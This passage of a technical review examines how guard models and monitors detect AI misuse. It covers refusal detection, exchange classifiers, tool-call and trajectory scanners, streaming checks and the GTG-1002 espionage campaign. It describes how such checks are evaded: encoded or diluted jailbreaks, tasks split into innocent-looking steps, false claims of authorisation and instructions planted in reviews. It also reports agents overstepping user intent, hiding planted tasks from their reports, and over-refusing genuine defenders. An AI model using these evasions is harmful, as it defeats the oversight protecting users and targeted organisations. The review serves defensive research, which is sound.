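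They applied the repair to seven guard models, leaving out the two that were already robust. With the phrase at the beginning, the average failure rate on WildGuard's test set fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and WildGuard's own rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The repair used only examples with the phrase at the beginning, but it also worked well on other positions and datasets. It was least effective for the smaller GuardReasoner, which still failed on 11.7% of the responses.

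The repair seems to make guard models raise more false alarms, which the headline figures don't show. Average recall rose from 72% to 77% while average F1 stayed at about 75%, which implies that average precision fell from about 80% to 74%. Harmful responses made up about a sixth of the test set. They are far rarer in ordinary traffic, so the extra false alarms would matter more there. The repair also requires access to the guard model's internals, which a customer of a closed moderation service doesn't have.

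### Safe completions

Mixed answers may become more common because some developers now train their models to give them. Under traditional refusal training, a model learns to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an alternative, which the company used for GPT-5.

The main example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the question was worded as a neutral calculation, but refused when the wording was a little more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. Safe-completion training instead aims to make the response safe, whatever the user's purpose.

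The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the model produces responses to safety-related prompts and earns a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here *s* measures how well the response follows the safety policy and *h* measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The helpfulness score can reflect a useful alternative as well as a direct answer. A dangerous answer that scores 0 for safety would earn a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A curt refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview that scores 1 and 0.6 would earn 0.6, so the model has a strong incentive to offer some help whenever it safely can.

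OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse if a prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, its answer depends on whether the response would make harm meaningfully easier. For example, a model may describe the commonly known methods of car thieves in broad terms, but it shouldn't give practical instructions. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, even if the information itself would be allowed.

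Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In a comparison of two otherwise similar models, the training improved safety on prompts with an unclear purpose and kept it about the same on malicious ones. GPT-5 also broke the policy less often than o3, though those two models differ in many other ways.

The helpfulness scores are more relevant to refusal monitoring. On a scale from 1 to 4, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice scores 2, and partial help or a concrete alternative scores 3. In the controlled comparison, the average score for safe responses to malicious prompts rose by more than a point, so many responses that would have been bare refusals must have contained more than a refusal.

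This could cause a refusal monitor to miss some attempts, because the model would give a general answer without refusing or mentioning what it had left out. But the remaining refusals might be better evidence of misuse. Requests with both good and bad uses, such as those from the cyber defenders in the earlier study, would more often receive partial help, while the model would still refuse explicitly malicious ones. This effect on the remaining refusals is plausible, but the OpenAI study didn't measure it.

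GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question would still be easy to detect. It opened by declining to give the technical details, then referred the user to safety standards and offered a checklist.

### Refusals in newer models

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a general shift in safety training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. The broadest evidence of how models now refuse comes from Li and colleagues, who sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, from older ones such as GPT-4o to GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models withheld what the user wanted in 77% of cases. In 90% of those responses they said so explicitly, and in 39% they also offered some safer help.

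Plain statements of refusal are therefore still common, although their wording has changed. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. A detector that relied on "I'm sorry" would have gone from finding nearly all of these refusals to finding almost none. Searching for phrases such as "against my guidelines" would also find few, because the 16 models cited their own rules in only 6% of refusals and gave an ethical or legal reason in 70%.

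Openly harmful prompts like these are the most likely to produce an explicit refusal. But one recent model refused far less often in a narrower test. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent four OpenAI models 50 requests to make chemical compounds more harmful. They used a phrase list to find refusals and a panel of language-model judges to find harmful answers.

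| Model | Refusals found | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 89.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 46.0% | 2.7% |

Almost every attempt against GPT-6-Luna failed, but fewer than half drew a refusal that the phrase list detected. A misuse monitor using the same list would have missed most of the attempts. Lee and colleagues don't report what the other responses contained. Some may have been safe completions or incorrect chemistry, and others may have been refusals in words that the list didn't include. This result covers one model in one narrow field, so it doesn't establish a general trend.

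The same study found a more worrying loss of refusals when the researchers placed models inside agents for scientific work, which add instructions, tools and repeated calls to the model. Inside an agent called DrugAgent, GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell from 98.7% to 18.7%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.3% to 50%. GPT-6-Luna had mostly stopped refusing without giving harmful help, but many of GPT-5.2's lost refusals were replaced by harmful answers. The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model gave harmful help, which is another reason to label harm separately.

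### Training on reasons alone

Future models might decline without any refusal sentence. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety training set into the stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the reasons that follow it. They then trained separate copies of four small open models on the statement, the reasons or both, using 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary ones for each copy.

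Models trained without the stock statement were much better at answering harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B properly answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on reasons alone, compared with 39% after training on both parts. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 75% and 49%. These results come from a strict judge that didn't count partial refusals or overly cautious answers as compliance. WildGuard's rules accept an answer with a disclaimer, so all four percentages might have been higher under them.

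Kim and Kim suggest that stock statements teach a model to react to alarming words instead of the meaning of the request. Reasons that named the specific act worked best, raising Llama's figure to 80%. Safety fell slightly. On one set of malicious instructions, training on reasons alone raised Llama's compliance rate from 2% to 6% and Mistral's from 0% to 6%.

When someone asked the reasons-only version of Llama how to blow up a house, it replied that this was illegal and dangerous and advised the user to seek professional help. A person would recognise this as a refusal, and so would WildGuard's rules. A list of direct refusal phrases would miss it, and adding warnings to the list would also flag many helpful answers, as the study of cyber defenders found. A detector would need to compare the response with the request to see that it didn't provide what the user wanted.

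With such a detector, the change could make refusals more useful as evidence. Llama failed to answer 29% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained on reasons alone, compared with 61% when trained on both parts. A monitor would therefore raise fewer than half as many false alarms on those prompts. It would still detect nearly all the harmful requests, because Llama declined at least 94% of them on both test sets.

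## Forbidden content in disguise: reading the answer with its question

A detector that compares the response with the request can also find disguised compliance, which looks harmless on its own.

### Why a harmful answer can look harmless

An answer's meaning may depend on the question. Suppose a pupil pastes a multiple-choice quiz into the tutoring application from the last section, and the model replies "B, D, A". The model has broken the rule against giving quiz answers, but a scanner that reads only the reply will find just three letters. People who want to evade a scanner can deliberately word their prompts so that the answer seems innocent on its own.

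*Calling the Bluff* (2026), which presents a detector for harmful conversations, tests sensitivity to context with pairs of dialogues that end in the same message. A scanner that reads only the last message must give both dialogues the same label, so it gets one wrong when only one is harmful.

The model can also change the form of the text, for example by encoding it. This is often less of a problem for an output scanner, because a capable one can interpret many encodings without the prompt. The harmful passage may also be a small part of a long, otherwise harmless text. The scanner can then read the passage directly but may give it too little weight.

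### How an exchange classifier works

An exchange classifier is a guard model that judges the response together with the prompt that produced it. Anthropic adopted the design after testing its earlier safeguards, which used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited this separation. In some, the harmful request became recognisable only once the model began to answer. In others, the answer made sense only alongside the prompt.

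The exchange classifier works in three steps:

1. It reads the prompt before the model answers, as an input check would.
2. If the prompt passes, the model starts writing. The classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation.
3. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. Otherwise the model continues.

The system stores the classifier's earlier computations, so it doesn't reprocess the whole conversation for every batch. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing type of input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the response as well. It needed no special training for the new task.

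In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how much reading the response improves a classifier. They collected 41,944 exchanges from seven open models. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, so the prompt was a poor predictor of whether an attempt had succeeded. They trained five classifiers on whole exchanges and tested them with and without the response. Their main measure summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, and random guessing would score about 0.04. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.05 with the prompt alone and 0.89 with both parts. The other four scored 0.38 to 0.51 with the prompt alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with both.

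Training on whole exchanges probably made the classifiers worse at judging prompts alone. More importantly, Mishra and colleagues didn't test responses alone, so their results show that reading the answer helps, but not whether adding the question to it helps further. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's red-teaming comparison

In a comparison published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack, or red-team, two systems. One had separate input and output classifiers, and the other had only the exchange classifier. Participants received eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and had to find a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards) that would work across the questions. The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

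To grade the answers, language models wrote a list of criteria for each question, based on the answer of a model without safeguards. A response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
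| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4, after 27 hours on average | 1, after 100 hours |
| Relative cost of the classifiers | 100% | 150% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The exchange classifier's two vulnerabilities are too few to establish this. It received about a quarter of all the queries, so if the two systems were equally vulnerable, it would be expected to have about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and would have two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. Even this calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, whereas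 people refine one attack over many queries.

The systems also protected different models. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depended mainly on the classifiers. The difference in classifier size seems more serious. The old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku 3.5, so some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model. A cleaner test would compare the exchange classifier with an output classifier of the same size.

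The larger model also accounts for the 50% increase in the cost of the safeguards (not of the whole service). Anthropic has since cut that cost by more than four-fifths with a cascade of exchange classifiers, which had a similar vulnerability rate (5 in 569,000 queries).

The exchange classifier doesn't seem to have gained its robustness by blocking more. In its first week of deployment it refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the separate classifiers. There is also a strong argument for the design that doesn't depend on the red-teaming counts. If an answer is harmful only in relation to its prompt, no amount of training will let an output-only scanner detect the harm reliably.

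### Worse answers under disguise

Disguise can make the model's answers worse, perhaps because the model has to maintain the disguise while answering. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. The model answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under another.

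Disguising an answer to get it past a scanner can make it less accurate, but the loss is much smaller for more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five scientific benchmarks. Nineteen of the jailbreaks encoded the text, and the rest used other methods such as role-play. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when set to think as long as possible. At that setting, Opus 4.6 with a jailbreak still did better on every benchmark than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

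Better decoding seems to explain much of the trend. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 could interpret encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. A disguise that ruins one model's answers may therefore barely affect its successor's. Averages across disguises also understate the danger, because an attacker can choose the disguise that reduces accuracy least.

The loss of accuracy may still matter for complicated work. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires much reasoning, but by only 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall of biology facts. In a preliminary test on an agent's task, the average loss was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. The five benchmarks were all multiple-choice, so they are weak evidence of how disguise affects long written instructions. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss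 of capability when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right given how quickly the loss has shrunk.

### Harmful passages in long text

An exchange classifier reads more text than an output scanner, and guard models often do badly on long text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded short examples from 17 safety test sets with harmless Wikipedia passages, producing texts of 256 to 32,768 words. Some examples were prompts and others were questions with their answers, so the test covers both input checks and exchange classifiers.

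They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a lenient setting, for 15 versions in all. Recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest texts and the longest. The guard models recognised harmless texts about as well as before, so they mostly failed by missing harmful content. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, although many of its outputs on the longest texts weren't usable verdicts. The most robust guard model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, fell from 84% to 69%.

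To test whether length itself was the problem, Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful example until it filled the space. With the stricter settings, average recall on these texts fell from 85% to 68%. With Wikipedia text as the filler, it fell from 76% to 25%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, the harmful passage's smaller share of the text. Measurements inside six of the guard models support this explanation. As the harmless text grew, the harmful passage's weight in each model's verdict fell by a factor of three to five.

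The texts were artificial, and a harmful answer inside an encyclopedia article doesn't look much like real traffic. But recall still fell by 33 to 41 points when Chen and colleagues used real conversations, computer code or Chinese text as the filler.

A simple remedy is to split the text into pieces of between 64 and 512 words, check each piece separately, and flag the whole text if any piece looks harmful. Chen and colleagues based the size of the pieces on the length of the text and left some texts whole. This raised the average F1 score of six guard models from 65% to 82% on the main test, and from 52% to 78% on one set of long outputs.

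Splitting the text requires more computation and could raise many more false alarms. A text of 32,768 words contains 64 pieces of 512 words. If a guard model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag nearly half of all harmless texts of that length.

Splitting a long answer into pieces also conflicts with the exchange classifier, because most pieces no longer have the question beside them. The scanner could again miss an answer whose meaning depends on the prompt. Attaching the prompt to every piece might help when the prompt is short, but this would need testing.

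### Whether a guard has to reason in words

A guard model can read both the question and the answer and still miss a concealed purpose. Some developers therefore train guard models, such as GuardReasoner, to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) report in *Safety Through Reasoning* that such guards need far fewer training examples to do well. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT-Guard* that guards that give a label without reasoning first often struggle with concealed intent, because people may ask about the same sensitive topic for study, for defence or to cause harm.

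The main objection is that written reasoning is slow and may not change the result. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested this by training the same small Llama model on the same data in two ways, once to write its reasoning before the labels and once to write only the labels. Over three runs, the average F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Na also had a reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning several times for each case. The majority verdict differed from the original in only about 5% of cases, so the guard's verdict seems to have been mostly fixed before it wrote anything.

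Reasoning can make a monitor miss more unsafe text when false alarms must be kept rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety classifier with and without reasoning, holding the false positive rate to 1%. The classifier found 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning, but only 13.8% with it. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it also pushed the classifier's confidence towards 0 or 100%, even when the verdict was wrong, so raising the threshold did little to separate mistaken flags from correct ones.

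These results are strong evidence against using written reasoning by default, but they don't settle whether it helps detect concealed intent. Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Most of the benchmark texts are short or reveal the harmful content early, unlike well-disguised texts.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), a later study of guards for text and images, found that a guard without reasoning scored slightly higher than a larger reasoning guard on responses (77.3% against 76.6%) but lower on prompts (75.9% against 78.7%). Na attributes most of the gap on prompts to images, but allows that reasoning may help with subtle intent there. A harmful answer usually states the harm openly, so detecting it takes little reasoning. Disguised answers are an exception and may be more like the difficult prompts.

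DT-Guard is closer to Na's position than the argument for DT-Guard suggests. Liu and colleagues used written reasoning only in training, and the finished guard directly outputs labels for intent, type of risk and safety. In their early training experiments, the average F1 score was 85.6% without any reasoning and 82.8% with reasoning on every example. It reached 86.0% when they included reasoning for all the borderline cases and about half of the others, but a gain of 0.4 points over no reasoning could easily be noise. The final score of 87.8% came after further training on cases that the guard had got wrong or judged inconsistently. That training also included written reasoning, so it's hard to tell how much the reasoning contributed.

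*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) takes a middle position. Its guard, CoLaGuard, replaces written reasoning with a fixed number of internal steps and matches GuardReasoner's accuracy at 12.9 times the speed. It also beats Llama Guard 3 by about 8 points, but the two were trained on different data, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

A better test would give pairs of dialogues like those in *Calling the Bluff* to two copies of one guard that differ only in whether they write out their reasoning. Without such a test, a guard that reads both sides of the exchange and labels it without written reasoning seems the better default. Written reasoning might still be worth the extra computation for a small number of suspicious exchanges, especially if a human reviewer needs an explanation.

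## Forbidden actions in disguise: tool calls and split tasks

A language model can act through tool calls, which are structured requests to another program, for example to run a command, edit a file or fetch a web page. The program returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The full sequence of calls, results and surrounding messages is called a trajectory.

Disguised text still contains the harmful content in some form, but a forbidden tool call can be identical to a permitted one. A call's harm depends on its target, the user's permissions, and the steps before and after it. Guard models for text rarely consider this context. Lenin and colleagues, for example, exclude tool calls from HaloGuard 2.0's scope unless they appear as text in the response.

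### One call in five settings

Suppose a shop uses an agent with access to its customer database, and the agent issues a call to copy all customer records to a folder named "archive-7". The call is the same in every row below.

| Circumstances | Status of the call |
|---|---|
| The manager asked for a backup, and the folder belongs to the shop. | Proper |
| The manager asked for a backup, but the folder belongs to a former supplier. | Prohibited because of the target |
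| A clerk asked how many customers the shop has. | Prohibited because nobody authorised a copy |
| The manager asked for a backup, but the agent skipped a step that shop policy requires, removing the card numbers. | Prohibited because of the missing step |
| A clerk asked for a summary of customer reviews, and one review contained an instruction to copy the records. | Prohibited, though the clerk did nothing wrong |

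A scanner that reads only the tool call has to give all five cases the same label. Telling them apart requires information about who owns the folder, what the user asked for, and what the agent had already done and read.

### Rules for single calls

The simplest scanner compares each call with a fixed rule, such as a list of folders that may receive customer records. An ordinary program can apply the rule, so there is no language model for clever wording to fool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal definition of such a monitor. It has a state, which is its memory of the task so far, and two functions:

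decide(state, tool, arguments) → allowed or denied, and a new state

update(state, the agent's latest step) → a new state

The update function lets the rules change during a task, so the monitor can, for instance, revoke a tool after the agent reads untrusted content. In the shop, the agent would lose the copying tool as soon as it opened a customer review, so the planted instruction would fail whatever its wording. But a manager who asked for a summary of reviews and then a backup in the same session wouldn't get the backup. A list of approved folders also wouldn't help in the case of the clerk who only wanted a customer count, if "archive-7" is on the list.

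### Comparing the call with the task

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review. A rule about approved vendors or amounts wouldn't catch this, so the scanner has to compare the tool call with the user's request.

Google does this in Chrome with a separate model called the User Alignment Critic, which rejects any proposed action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page can't influence it directly. Google acknowledges that this also leaves it with less context.

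Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each tool call so that the user doesn't have to approve every one. Auto mode has been the default on several plans since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The website gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's evaluation of the classifier, which has two stages. On 10,000 real tool calls, the full classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4%, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. But it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. On 1,000 artificial cases of data theft, the full classifier missed 5.7% and the first stage alone missed 1.8%.

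With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those cases also involve an overeager agent, not a person attempting misuse. Even at a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that made 100 harmless calls would have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

Anthropic warns in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it lacks information about the environment. Both problems appear in the shop, where the clerk's intent might be unclear and a scanner might lack information about who owns "archive-7". Users can reduce the second problem by listing the domains and storage they trust. gu-log notes that Claude Code trusts only the current code repository by default.

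*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents TS-Guard, a guard model that checks each tool call before it runs. TS-Guard reads the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, then labels whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe.

One of the test sets uses tasks from AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark that originally measured how often agents refused harmful tasks and how much of each task they completed. On the tool calls in this set, TS-Guard reached an F1 score of 90.2%, and the text guard Qwen3Guard reached 86.3%. But most of the calls were unsafe, so flagging every call would have scored 83.6%.

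A harder test uses AgentDojo, where the user's task is harmless and a tool result contains the harmful instruction. The published accuracy and recall imply the false positive rates below.

| Guard | Unsafe calls found | Safe calls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard | 89.5% | 7.4% |

The two text guards missed most of the unsafe calls, presumably because the calls looked like ordinary work. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, caught them all but also flagged most of the safe calls. TS-Guard did far better, even though its training data didn't include AgentDojo. But its false positive rate of 7.4% per call is still high. If the errors were independent, TS-Guard would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of harmless ten-call tasks.

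### Judging the whole trajectory

Some violations become visible only over several steps. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents guard models that read an agent's complete trajectory as a list of actions and the observations that followed them. A trajectory is unsafe if any step is unsafe. If the agent refuses or ignores a malicious instruction, the trajectory counts as safe, so a monitor meant to find failed attempts would also need a refusal detector.

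The laboratory generated its training data by choosing a source of risk, a way for the agent to fail and a resulting harm, then having a model write a trajectory around them. In the safe versions, the agent noticed the risk and dealt with it. GPT-5.4 added written reasoning to each example. The laboratory then kept the 1,000 or so examples that it calculated would most help the guard reach correct verdicts.

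Its own test, ATBench, contains 503 safe and 497 unsafe trajectories. The most accurate version of AgentDoG 1.5, which has 4 billion parameters, found 75.7% of the unsafe ones, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 19% of the safe ones. GPT-5.4 found 87.1% but wrongly flagged about 40%. Text guards again did very badly. Llama Guard 3 found 3.8% of the unsafe trajectories, and Qwen3Guard found 0.4%.

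*BraveGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, reports a higher recall of 95.2% on ATBench, with 86.4% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.1%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the safe trajectories. They also imply that only about 44% of its test trajectories were unsafe, so it probably used a different version of ATBench, and its scores may not be comparable with AgentDoG 1.5's.

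With a false positive rate of around 20%, these guards would be unworkable if they scanned every task and each flag stopped the agent or went to a person. They could still be useful for rechecking trajectories that another scanner had already flagged.

General safety labels also omit an organisation's own rules. PolicyGuardBench, one of the tests that *UniGuard* (2026) uses, pairs each trajectory with a written policy, and the task is to judge whether the agent broke it. In the shop, the policy might require the agent to remove card numbers before copying any records. If the agent skipped that step, a guard that looks only for forbidden actions could miss the violation, because copying the records is allowed. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) finds that most guards and benchmarks for agents have this gap, because they check only whether the agent is performing a forbidden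 action.

Jiao and Anderson tested how well guard models recognise a mismatch between a call and its circumstances. They used pairs of trajectories with identical messages and final calls, which differed only in the description of the called tool. The unsafe version had some information removed from that description. The verdicts of three guard models were no better than chance at picking the unsafe member of each pair, but a simple measurement of the models' internal activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly.

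Jiao and Anderson therefore built TACIT, a small classifier that reads a general-purpose model's internal activations while the model processes an agent's trajectory. This model is separate from the agent, so TACIT doesn't need access to the agent's internals. They compared TACIT with existing guards on six benchmarks, using the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories. The best version of TACIT scored 86.2%, compared with 62.3% for the strongest existing guard, an earlier AgentDoG model.

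Most of that lead disappeared when TACIT had no training examples from the benchmark it was tested on. Its average fell to 65.7%, against 61.1% for AgentDoG. On TraceSafe, the source of the matched pairs, it fell from 86.5% to 48.3%, about what random guessing would score. The useful information may well be present in the model, but a classifier trained on one collection of trajectories often fails to detect it in another. A company whose agents use unusual tools will therefore probably get worse results than the published ones unless it trains the guard on its own trajectories.

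### Tasks split into harmless parts

A user can also divide a prohibited task into requests that each look innocent. To test this, Pramod and colleagues started with 582 harmful tasks, each split into 3 to 13 requests, and 583 harmless counterparts. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated the tool results.

They then had language models monitor each conversation as it unfolded and score how suspicious it was from 1 to 10. A sequential monitor reads everything so far before giving each score, so it can judge the accumulated steps together. The results below use Gemma 4 as the monitor, with the false positive rate limited to 10%.

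| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Recall on split tasks | Recall on planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The action in it | 78.4% | 81.5% |
| The whole conversation so far | The overall intent | 95.6% | Could not meet the limit |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 99.7% |

Reading the history clearly helped on split tasks, but a monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78% of them. Many of these attacks must therefore contain a step that looks suspicious by itself. A more careful attacker would try to avoid such steps, and Pramod and colleagues caution that their results don't establish robustness against a deliberate adversary.

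The monitor that rated overall intent did badly on planted instructions, with a false positive rate of at least 63% at any usable threshold. This is partly because the test counts a transcript as benign if the agent refused the planted instruction. The monitor therefore often correctly detected attempted misuse, but its score didn't show whether the attempt had worked. Rating the agent's action solves that problem. A provider that wants to find both attempts and successes could record the intent and action scores separately.

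Timing matters too, because a flag can't undo a completed action. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those messages counts as timely, but one at message 71 is too late.

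On split tasks, the monitors that rated actions raised their first flag inside the window in only 33% to 50% of cases. Nearly all the mistimed flags came early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Early flags are less serious than late ones if they only prompt closer monitoring, but a system that stopped the agent at every flag would interrupt people on weak evidence.

Refusals were also a problem here. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful transcripts but changed them so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that rated actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. These flags, too, are evidence of an attempt but not of a harmful action.

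### The GTG-1002 campaign

A real attack in 2025 used the same approach on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its software divided each operation into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

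The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This kind of lie is a serious problem for scanners that compare a tool call with the stated task, because the calls fit the false story. Reading the whole trajectory may not be enough either, since authorised testers take many of the same steps. Analysing the conversation cannot establish whether the target's owner agreed to the test. The models in the earlier study of cyber defenders made the opposite mistake and refused genuine defenders more often when those defenders mentioned their authorisation.

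Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, reaching several operations per second at its peak. It doesn't identify the detector or report how many false alarms it raised. The case shows that sustained activity can reveal an attack made of ordinary-looking steps, but not how reliably.

Counting suspicious techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares the group with other accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack methods, more than the median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used even more. GTG-1002 still received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to the way it chained techniques together with little human involvement. The score also depends on who the attacker is and how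 much damage they did or could do, so a state-sponsored group with successful intrusions would rank highly whatever its methods. Still, the comparison is a good reason to look at how steps connect, and Anthropic is developing signals to detect this kind of multistep activity.

### Planted instructions and the user's intent

When an agent does something prohibited, the user may not have asked for it. According to SecurityWeek, Google has warned that attackers can plant instructions in malicious websites, third-party content embedded in a page, and other people's posts, such as reviews. In the AgentDojo attack that Pramod and colleagues used, the planted text is written as if it came from the user. The researchers also had the agent leave the planted task out of its final report, so a real user might never learn that the agent had done it.

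TS-Guard's separate labels are useful here. For an unsafe call, the labels for the request and the third-party link suggest where the push came from:

| Is the request harmful? | Is the call linked to a third-party attack? | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The user |
| No | Yes | Whoever planted the instruction |
| No | No | The agent's own mistake, or a user whose purpose isn't visible |
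| Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The third row is the most ambiguous, because it would include both a user who splits a task into innocent-looking requests and a user whose agent was overeager. The second row isn't conclusive either, because a user could write the planted document and then blame it. The scores given earlier for TS-Guard measure only whether it judged the call's safety correctly, so they don't show how well it identifies the source.

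Investigators also need a record of what the agent read. In the shop, a log of the agent's calls would show that it copied the customer records during the clerk's session, which would make the clerk look responsible. Only the text of the review would show where the instruction came from. Google's critic can't supply this evidence, because it never receives the web content. Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate scanner that checks files, web pages and other tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If a provider stored that scanner's flags next to the tool calls, investigators could check whether a planted instruction came before the prohibited action. An unflagged page wouldn't rule out a planted instruction, since the scanner could have missed it.

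## Scoring an answer while it is being written

An agent can hold back a tool call until a scanner has checked it, but most chat services display an answer while the model is still writing. If the scanner scans only complete answers, the user has already seen the whole answer before the scan finishes. Withholding each answer until then would make users wait longer. A streaming scanner scores the response token by token as the model writes it, so the service can stop the model partway through.

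An unfinished answer is often ambiguous. Suppose the tutoring application from earlier, which may not give quiz answers, has written "The capital of Australia is". The next word might be "Canberra", or the sentence might continue "easy to find in an atlas". A scanner that stops the model here may cut off a good answer, but if it waits for another word, the pupil may read the forbidden one. Lenin and colleagues therefore count two timing errors besides the usual false alarms and misses. A scanner can fire too early, on an opening that would have stayed harmless, or too late, after the user has seen the harmful part.

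The November 2026 report on HaloGuard 2.0 describes the design of a streaming scanner in unusual detail, including a serious fault in its first version.

### A label for every token

HaloGuard 2.0 is a small guard model with 0.8 billion parameters. After each token of the response, it calculates a probability:

p(t) = probability that the response so far is unsafe, given the prompt and the first t tokens of the response

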